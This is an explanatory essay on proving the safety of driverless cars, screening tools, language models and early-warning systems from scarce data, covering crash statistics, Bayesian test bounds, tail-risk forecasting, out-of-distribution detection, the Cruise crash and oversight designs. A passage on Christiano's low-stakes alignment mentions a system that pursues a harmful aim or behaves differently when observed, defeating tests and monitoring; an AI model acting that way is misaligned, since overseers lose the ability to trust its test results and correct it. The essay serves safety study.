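| Crash type | Injury crashes, human estimate | Injury crashes, Waymo | Airbag crashes, human estimate | Airbag crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 241 | 12 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 57 | 34 |
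| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | – | – |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
| Sideways contact | 68 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | – | – |
| Secondary (after another crash) | 55 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | – | – |
| Head-on | – | – | 13 | 9 |

These numbers rule out chance as an explanation for the difference at intersections, and for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The differences in head-on and secondary airbag crashes are not statistically significant, so it is unclear from the data whether Waymo's cars avoid these better than people do.

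#### Deaths alone

Waymo's record is too short to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had none, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.09. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately in this comparison because it considers the mileage too low for a significant result. It reports three serious crashes, a category that includes fatal ones. If each had killed one person, the upper bound would be about 2.9 per 100 million miles. The national rate is only a rough comparison, since it includes freeways and country roads.

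The large reduction in serious crashes is still a reason to expect fewer deaths, because most kinds of crash that can kill people can also seriously injure them. The inference would fail if the software had a rare fault that was unusually likely to kill.

#### New software and new cities

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, which makes the totals large enough to analyse but can hide a bad release, such as the August 2025 update that introduced the school bus fault. At Waymo's reported pace of more than four million miles a week, a release in use for six weeks covers about 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about five serious crashes and 0.26 deaths over that distance. A release with no more than one serious crash therefore very probably has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers, but no single release is likely to be in use long enough for a separate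 comparison of deaths.

Waymo's estimate of the reduction in serious crashes has risen from 92% in an earlier update to 95%. These similar results are weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because every update includes all the miles from the previous ones.

A new city presents the same problem. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance. By June 2026, the mileage had grown to 8.6 million and the expected number of serious crashes to about 1.9. Waymo had none, which it shows as a 100% reduction, but cars no better than average human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time. In Austin, where the expected number was about 3.6, the chance of such cars having none was about 3%.

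#### The choice of human benchmark

The size of the reduction depends partly on the human drivers in the comparison. Waymo's injury crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) than in Phoenix (0.56). Yet its reported reduction is larger in San Francisco (90% compared with 71%) because its estimate for human drivers there is more than three times as high. Waymo adjusts these estimates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this increase, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

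Quartz reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* is one such evaluation, published by IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample.

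The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they cover. Insurance claims provide a partial substitute. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than those in recent car models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, and the results do not show how Waymo performs on freeways or in snow, which is rare in its five areas.

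### Starting from earlier evidence

The rule of three doesn't use anything an engineer knows before the test begins. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify that much detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a conservative version in which the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε, and a lower limit that no real system's failure rate could fall below. Of all the detailed beliefs that fit these statements, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

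If there have been no failures and the assessor wants to show that the rate is below p, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. A rate just above p is too high, but a clean record is less able to rule it out than any higher rate. After n clean miles, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{rate} \le p) = \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

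Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(19\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p - \varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim to be demonstrated is only that it is as safe as they are:

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
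| 10% | 476 million |

Starting from even odds leads to almost the same requirement as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The method would also shorten testing in the screening programme. If engineers were 90% sure that uncaught mix-ups occurred less than once in ten million scans, about 75,000 clean scans would be enough to support a limit of one in 100,000. Collecting them would take a year and a half instead of six years.

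The 90% itself needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, checks of simple backup systems that can bring the car to a safe stop, and the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record provides only weak support. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight earlier products, all known to have met the goal. If the goal is 100 times stricter than human driving, each product would have had to drive billions of miles to show that it met the goal.

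After one death, the same theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The worst case then places the 90% belief that the car met its goal at the floor, the lowest death rate considered. A death is nearly impossible at that rate, so a single one counts heavily against the belief. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than the goal itself.

Finally, earlier miles count in full only if the assessor is certain that the new version or city is no more dangerous than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after 69 million clean miles, a new version needs another 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure of this. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original did.

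### Releasing gradually

Developers can also use a record of safe use at a small scale as evidence for use at a larger one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a tool that has processed 100,000 scans without a failure has a 91% chance of processing the next 10,000 without one, but only a 9% chance for the next million. Each stage of a gradual release should therefore be small compared with the use so far.

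With gradual release, a failure occurs while few people are exposed and the developer can still stop. Suppose the tool has a fault that harms one patient in 20,000, and hospitals take three months to notice. A national service that adopted the tool at once for a million scans a year would harm about 12 patients in that time. The five-site programme would probably harm none or one. Gradual release doesn't improve the odds of reaching a million clean scans, because the chances for successive stages multiply to the same 9% however many stages there are.

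Expanding in stages gives protection only if failures become visible before the next stage begins. Missed cancers may take two years to appear, so expanding every month would give almost no protection against them. The early sites must also resemble the later ones, and the software must stay much the same throughout.

Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, and regulations that regulators review on a schedule and can tighten or relax as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life, as a political decision about risk. Waymo supports early release by citing other RAND work, whose modelling found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This argument assumes that the cars are slightly safer, but nobody could have shown by test-driving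 before release that they cause fewer deaths.

### Simulating dangerous situations

Most miles of ordinary driving contain nothing that could cause a crash. A simulator can skip them and generate only dangerous situations, after which the developer weights each result by how often that situation occurs on the road:

$$\text{failures per mile} = \sum_s (\text{encounters with } s \text{ per mile}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid s).$$

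Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the pedestrian in three of 10,000 simulated encounters. This situation then contributes 0.3 collisions per 100 million miles. The car would have to drive a billion miles on real roads to meet it 10,000 times.

The first weakness is that the weights may be wrong. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the developer thinks, the true risk from this situation is twice the estimate. The simulator may also be unrealistic. If low sun blinds the real cameras in one encounter in 1,000, causing a collision each time, and the simulator leaves out the glare, the true failure rate is more than four times the estimate. Running more simulations narrows the margin of error but does not correct these errors. The sum also leaves out every situation that nobody listed.

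Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) add in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that developers have no sound rule for when to stop testing. A developer may have tested every category on a list without knowing how much risk is left, because covering a category doesn't measure how often the car fails in it. Deliberately difficult tests may find faults that would rarely matter on the road, while ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that people will meet most often. Their analysis found that neither approach is always better. Simulated tests can still support estimates of overall risk, provided the developer knows how often the simulated situations occur in real driving.

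Waymo has used simulation to address the lack of data on deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results are good evidence that the software doesn't repeat common human mistakes, but they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make, because the original crashes involved only human drivers.

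### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so a hospital can estimate their rate sooner. If the screening tool makes a mix-up on one scan in 10,000 and staff catch nine out of ten, one scan in 100,000 has an uncaught mix-up. Staff should catch four or five mix-ups in the programme's first year, long before the hospital could expect the first uncaught one. Dividing the rate of caught mix-ups by nine gives an estimate of the rate of uncaught ones.

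That estimate depends on the ratio, and a ratio from one setting can be badly wrong in another. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers has about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Applied to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, that ratio predicts about ten serious crashes, but there were only about three. The method would have made Waymo's cars look more dangerous than they are, and it would make a system whose few failures tend to be severe look safer than it is.

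People can also change the ratio by trusting the system more. Developers of driverless cars often count disengagements, which occur when control passes to a human driver. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a falling count does not prove safety. As the software improves, drivers may pay less attention and fail to intervene when they should, which also lowers the count. A company that expects to be judged by disengagements has a reason to reduce them even where intervening would be safer. In the screening programme, radiologists who stopped checking names would report fewer near misses while more mix-ups reached patients.

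### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a test set

A developer can learn more from each test of a language model than from each test of a car, because the developer can ask the model the same question many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use repeated answers to forecast failures that haven't occurred yet. For each query they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may produce only good answers in a normal test and still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Much of the risk in a large release comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

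Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for large n

$$-\ln\left(-\ln Q(n)\right) \approx \alpha \ln n + \beta.$$

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it. The formula implies that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.0001% for the worst query in 100 and 0.01% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third, the probability is 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, and one more such fall gives 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

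Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested such forecasts on the company's models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. For harmful answers to deliberately provocative queries, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. Low forecasts give developers false confidence, and the new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

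The forecasts rest on only ten queries, so a different test set can change them considerably. The largest extrapolation covered about three orders of magnitude, whereas a popular model may answer billions of queries a day. Butler and Finelli's program needed an extrapolation of more than 11 orders of magnitude to reach its target, and a straight line may not hold that far out. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. They acknowledge that real users may ask new kinds of questions and that attackers may adapt.

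*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that a related method gave reliable forecasts for unseen queries. The test used 30% of its 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each) to make forecasts for the other 70%. That unseen set was little more than twice as large as the set used for forecasting, so the result supports the statistical approach but provides little evidence about forecasts for a release thousands of times larger than the test.

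The method is harder to apply to the screening tool, which gives a scan the same score every time. A developer could instead study the lowest-scoring cancers in the test set and estimate how often a cancer will score even lower. That could work for small or faint tumours, because size and faintness vary continuously. It would not predict mix-ups between two patients' results, which don't depend on how visible a tumour is.

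## Preparing for situations that no dataset contains

A mix-up between two patients' results is rare, but a hospital can name it, look for it and put an upper bound on its rate. Other failures come from situations that nobody has thought of. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) separates known unknowns, hazards that people have identified but only partly understand, from unknown unknowns, which nobody has identified. Which category a hazard falls into can depend on who is looking. A developer may never have heard of a parasitic infection that resembles lung cancer on a scan, while a radiologist from a country where it is common might recognise it at once.

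Once a developer has identified a hazard, they can collect more examples of it, simulate it or stage it on a test track. For hazards that nobody has identified, the developer can only estimate how often unfamiliar cases will arise, try to recognise them when they do, and limit the damage if the system gets them wrong.

### Estimating how much the data have missed

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to make this estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a radiologist sorts 10,000 scans into kinds, for example by anatomy, implants, earlier illnesses and image faults. If f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once and n is the number of scans, then

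$$P(\text{next case is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

With 30 kinds seen once, the estimate is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. That is about 150 of the screening programme's 50,000 scans a year.

This works because any of the 10,000 scans could just as easily have come last. Exactly 30 of them are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 9,999, so the last scan had a 30 in 10,000 chance of being a new kind, and the next scan has almost the same chance. If 12 kinds appear exactly twice, the usual 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 80 to 220 scans a year.

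A related formula predicts how many new kinds will turn up in a further sample. If that sample is t times as large as the old one, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of kinds seen once, twice and three times, the formula begins t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃. With f₁ = 30, f₂ = 12 and f₃ = 6, the first three terms for another 10,000 scans are 30 − 12 + 6, or 24 new kinds. For a full year of 50,000 scans they are 150 − 300 + 750, which is useless as a forecast. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the formula performs well only up to t = 1 and can become unstable beyond that.

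Both results depend on how finely the radiologist sorts the scans. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with recordings from two people wearing motion sensors. It measures the share of cases whose kind has fewer than a chosen number of examples. Sorting by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share rose as the kinds became narrower.

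In both the motion data and the hospital admissions, about 95% of cases belong to kinds with fewer than five examples. This figure is weak evidence of how well a model would perform, because a model may handle a rare diagnosis well if it resembles a common one. The hospital sample also had only 275 admissions, sorted by main diagnosis code, so most codes were bound to be rare. The calculation used the observed frequencies instead of the Good-Turing formula.

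The Good-Turing estimate also does not account for severity. The 150 unfamiliar scans could all show harmless implants, or one could show a condition that kills the patient within days. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of case by the harm an error would cause, but nobody can choose a weight for a kind that nobody has seen. The estimate also assumes that next year's scans will come from the same population, so an estimate made in 2019 would have accounted for unusual implants and rare infections, but not for COVID-19.

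### When many rare hazards add up

A developer might hope to deal with surprises by repairing each one as it appears. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows that this can fail even if every repair is perfect. He imagines two driverless cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles, then drive a billion test miles. They differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are:

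| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all once |
| Good-Turing chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | Almost zero | About 99% |
| Average distance between surprises after repairs | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

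If there are 100,000 kinds of hazard, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 successful repairs make the car only 1% safer. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because the rare kinds together account for much of the total. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may then cost more than any company can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good. The third row of the table, which applies the Good-Turing formula to Koopman's numbers, suggests a check. If most events in a company's log of surprises have happened only once, further repairs of the same sort will achieve little.

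The argument depends on how heavy the tail is for real driving, which nobody knows. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. One fix can also cover many kinds of unexpected situations. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path doesn't need separate training for sofas, ladders and cows. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that its software handles many situations its engineers never listed.

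Ordinary things can combine in ways that change what a car should do. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should stop at the fixed sign and go when the way is clear, but it should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it round. The training data may contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs without containing both scenes. The number of such combinations grows much faster than the number of objects, so it is implausible that a company could collect them all.

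### Recognising an unfamiliar case

No dataset covers every situation, so many developers add a detector meant to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, which are cases unlike anything in the data the system was built on. The detector scores each input, and if the score crosses a threshold, the system abstains and passes the case to a person.

One common score is the model's confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the detector treats the input as unfamiliar if the highest probability is low. Another score uses h, the network's internal list of numbers for the image. The detector measures how far h lies from the average list μ_c for each class c in the training data, and takes the smallest distance:

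$$d(x) = \min_c\; (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu_c).$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance uses the matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers normally vary, to give more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images differ little.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither score measures unfamiliarity. Low confidence means that none of the model's possible answers scores clearly above the others, which also happens when a scan is familiar but ambiguous, such as one with a faint nodule. High confidence doesn't prove that an input is familiar. A model trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog has the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

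Distance measures fail for a similar reason. Training doesn't reward a network for learning features that don't help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network represented dogs and cats in nearly the same way.

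Larger networks did better but had the same weakness. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose which features to measure. This raised the AUC by more than ten percentage points on average. But features chosen for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at recognising others, and in real use nobody has examples of unexpected inputs in advance. Li and colleagues also found that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers did not solve the basic problem.

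Detecting unfamiliar cases also has theoretical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that if familiar and unfamiliar cases may overlap, no algorithm that sees only familiar data can get as close as possible to the best detector for every kind of unfamiliar data, even as the training data grow. This is because the same image could belong to either group. Under some conditions, it remains impossible even when the two groups never overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that this impossibility can hold even under a looser definition of learning.

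These theorems rule out a universal detector, but most hospitals would ask for much less. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some practical settings, for example when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. A detector could therefore probably stop a knee scan from reaching the lung screening tool, as could a simple check of the body part recorded in the file. Unfamiliar scans that look like ordinary lungs are harder to detect.

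### What it takes to hand cases to people

Even a good detector mostly flags familiar cases for human review, because unfamiliar ones are so rare. Suppose the lung programme's detector catches 80% of the 150 unfamiliar scans a year and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 2,600 scans a year, or 50 a week, of which fewer than one in 20 would be unfamiliar. It would also miss the other 30 unfamiliar scans. The extra work is no problem while radiologists read every scan anyway, but a hospital that uses the tool to clear scans without a human reader would need staff to review the flagged ones, and those staff would have to stay alert through long runs of ordinary scans.

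Robotaxi companies rely on remote workers for the same purpose. Koopman argues that these workers are essential to safety and that the arrangement depends on four conditions. The car has to detect when it needs help, which is difficult because learned models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar cases. The worker has to understand the scene, perhaps including events from before the request. The worker needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem. The worker's mistakes must also be rare, because the car often can't correct them, as in Austin, when a remote worker wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals.

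Demand for remote help can also surge. If a company has 50 remote workers, each request takes a minute, and a power cut leads 1,000 cars to ask for help at once, the last car waits 20 minutes. A company that staffs for an average day would have too few workers when unexpected situations are most common.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had no time to get help, and its software didn't detect that it needed any. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two outside investigations that Cruise made public.

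The Cruise car tracked the woman as she crossed its lane against the signal. The software predicted that she would be clear in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. She then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software's predicted paths for her and for a Nissan in that lane were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the Cruise car's lane. The car would have avoided her if it had braked immediately, but it sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

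The software then classified the impact as a side collision, for which its normal response was to pull over. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before driving on with the woman underneath, at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. It stopped when the software detected a wheel slipping. Cruise says a mapping error also contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

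Cruise staff used phrases like "insane hypothetical" to describe the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision. Yet in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rate would mean between three and 27 such collisions over the distance Waymo's cars have now covered. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was below the lower end of Cruise's estimate would have taken 300 million miles without such a collision.

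The dragging could have been prevented without anyone foreseeing the whole sequence. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote help and locate every nearby pedestrian, including any under the car, before it moves. This would block some lanes, and Cruise had already drawn criticism for cars that stopped and held up traffic. The software had one general rule of this kind. When it lost track of the woman, it still braked for the unidentified object ahead, on the assumption that the object might be a person.

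Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the car still in the same circumstances, but the public never saw how well it worked in wider use. When NHTSA, the road safety regulator, closed its investigation, its *ODI Resume* (2025) noted that Cruise had gone out of business and that none of its systems remained on public roads.

### Nuclear early warning

Cruise could at least study its crash and change the software. Nuclear early warning systems, which use satellites and radar to detect missile launches, have to work without data from a real nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever suffered one. Engineers can test the sensors on trial launches and simulated attacks, but they can't measure the system's sensitivity to a real attack.

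On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar had detected no missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new satellites. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had reported an attack, but relations with the United States were unusually tense, and a mistaken launch could have killed many millions of people.

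Bayes' rule supports his scepticism. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and the satellites detect every attack but raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm then has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. If radar has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated, both systems raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, so a double alarm has about an even chance of being real. A second sensor that sunlight on clouds can't fool is therefore valuable, but even odds are still a terrible basis for starting a nuclear war. The calculation also depends on the prior probability of an attack, which nobody can measure.

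Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would not work for every false alarm. In November 1979, American warning displays mistakenly showed a simulated attack as a large Soviet strike. Officers checked the sensors directly and found no missiles.

An AI system trained to do Petrov's job would also have only simulated examples of attacks, while most of its examples of peace would be real recordings. It could score highly by learning to tell simulations from recordings, just as the mammography model could recognise abnormal images by their source. Collecting more of both would not remove this shortcut, and monitoring might not reveal it until a real attack.

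### When monitoring is enough

Monitoring is an adequate safeguard if the harm done before someone corrects a fault is tolerable. A rough estimate is

$$\text{expected harm} \approx \text{cases per day} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{harm per error} \times \text{days until stopped}.$$

The table applies this to an invented film recommender, the earlier screening tool whose sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and early warning. For the screening tool, the table includes only the extra errors from this decline.

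| System | Errors per day | Days until stopped | Errors before correction | Harm per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender, one million suggestions a day, 1% bad | 10,000 | 7 | 70,000 | A dull evening |
| Screening tool, radiologists read every scan, misses known after six weeks | 0.14 | 108 | 15 | Usually none, since radiologists find nine in ten of these cancers |
| Screening tool working alone, misses known after a year | 0.14 | 430 | 59 | A cancer goes untreated |
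| Nuclear early warning | Very few | Too late after the first | 1 | Possibly a nuclear war |

The recommender needs the least protection, even though it makes by far the most errors. The two screening rows involve the same fault in the same software, but monitoring is a reasonable safeguard only where the radiologists also read the scans.

The formula can make a rare fault look safer than it is. A monitor that reacts to harmful errors can't act before the first one, so at least one error will do harm before the fault is corrected, however low the error rate. For the Cruise fault, that harm was one severe injury. A slow response adds to the risk. Cruise's chief executive considered the crash an "extremely rare event", and the company kept its driverless cars running for about three weeks until California suspended its permits.

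Paul Christiano distinguishes low from high stakes using a stricter version of the same calculation. His ρk multiplies the number of decisions made before retraining (cases per day times days) by the most harm one decision could do, whereas the formula above uses the error rate and the average harm. His figure therefore covers a system that fails on every case in the worst possible way. This is far too pessimistic for ordinary faults, since the screening tool makes 15 extra errors in the about 15,000 scans it handles over 108 days. It is the safer figure if errors could occur all together, for example because of a corrupted update or a system that pursues a harmful aim.

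Christiano's *low stakes alignment* argues that if developers keep retraining a system, its total loss compared with a well-behaved system should grow no faster than the square root of the number of decisions. With 100 times as many decisions, the bound on the total loss is only ten times as large, so the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks. Christiano can't prove this for neural networks and relies on an analogy with simpler models. He also warns that small decisions can add up to a disaster if people don't understand what the system is doing, since retraining corrects only errors that somebody recognises. A system that behaves differently when observed weakens both safeguards, because its test results and monitored cases don't represent what it does the rest of the time.

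### Protections that don't depend on foreseeing the problem

When monitoring would catch errors too late, a developer has to lower the error rate or the harm per error before release. The simplest way is to use the system in fewer circumstances. A lung tool that accepts scans from only three named machines will receive fewer unfamiliar scans than one that accepts any scan. The limits work best when software enforces them using reliable information, such as the machine's identity in the scan file. They work badly when the system has to recognise the excluded situation itself, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. The drawback of narrower use is that patients and passengers outside the limits get no benefit.

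An independent check can stop some dangerous actions whatever caused them. Koopman describes a design in which a complex program, the doer, proposes actions, and a simple one, the checker, blocks any that would take the system outside a region known to be safe. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller runs alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. With such designs, engineers have to prove only that the simpler part is correct.

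This is harder for a driverless car, because detecting what is on the road is more error-prone than steering. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional checker can't be simple enough to verify while also avoiding needless interventions and catching real dangers. A checker that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, will miss a motorcycle if it brakes only when 90% of the beams return from something close. If it brakes at 10%, it may stop for snow. Adding software that can distinguish snow from a motorcycle makes the checker complex again.

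One solution is to require the main program to show that the road ahead is clear. It selects lidar readings as evidence, and a checker confirms that these are far enough away and close enough together to leave no gap for an obstacle above a certain size. The checker took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part that selects the readings. On a one-tenth-scale car, the checker allowed driving through confetti that stood in for snow, and it stopped the car when the main program wrongly ignored plastic cables that stood in for branches.

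The checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it could miss a tall but very thin object. It might not have helped the woman under the Cruise car either, since the road ahead can be clear while someone is beneath the wheels. An independent check protects only against the dangers its designers chose to measure, but it covers every cause of those dangers, including unforeseen ones.

Physical limits reduce the harm from errors that get past every check. Halving a car's speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter, whether the cause is glare, a bad map or something nobody has imagined. A maximum dose built into an infusion pump works the same way. Both limits can also prevent the right action, since a patient may need an unusually large dose and a slow car on a freeway is itself a hazard, so the best limits are those that normal use rarely reaches.

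Making actions reversible gives monitoring time to work. A screening tool that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans can delay a diagnosis, but it can't discharge a patient. In nuclear strategy, submarines that could survive a first strike allow a government to wait for confirmation instead of launching on a warning. Developers still have to check that the cautious action is safe. Cruise's car pulled over to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", but a car that stops where it is can end up on a railway crossing or in the path of an ambulance.
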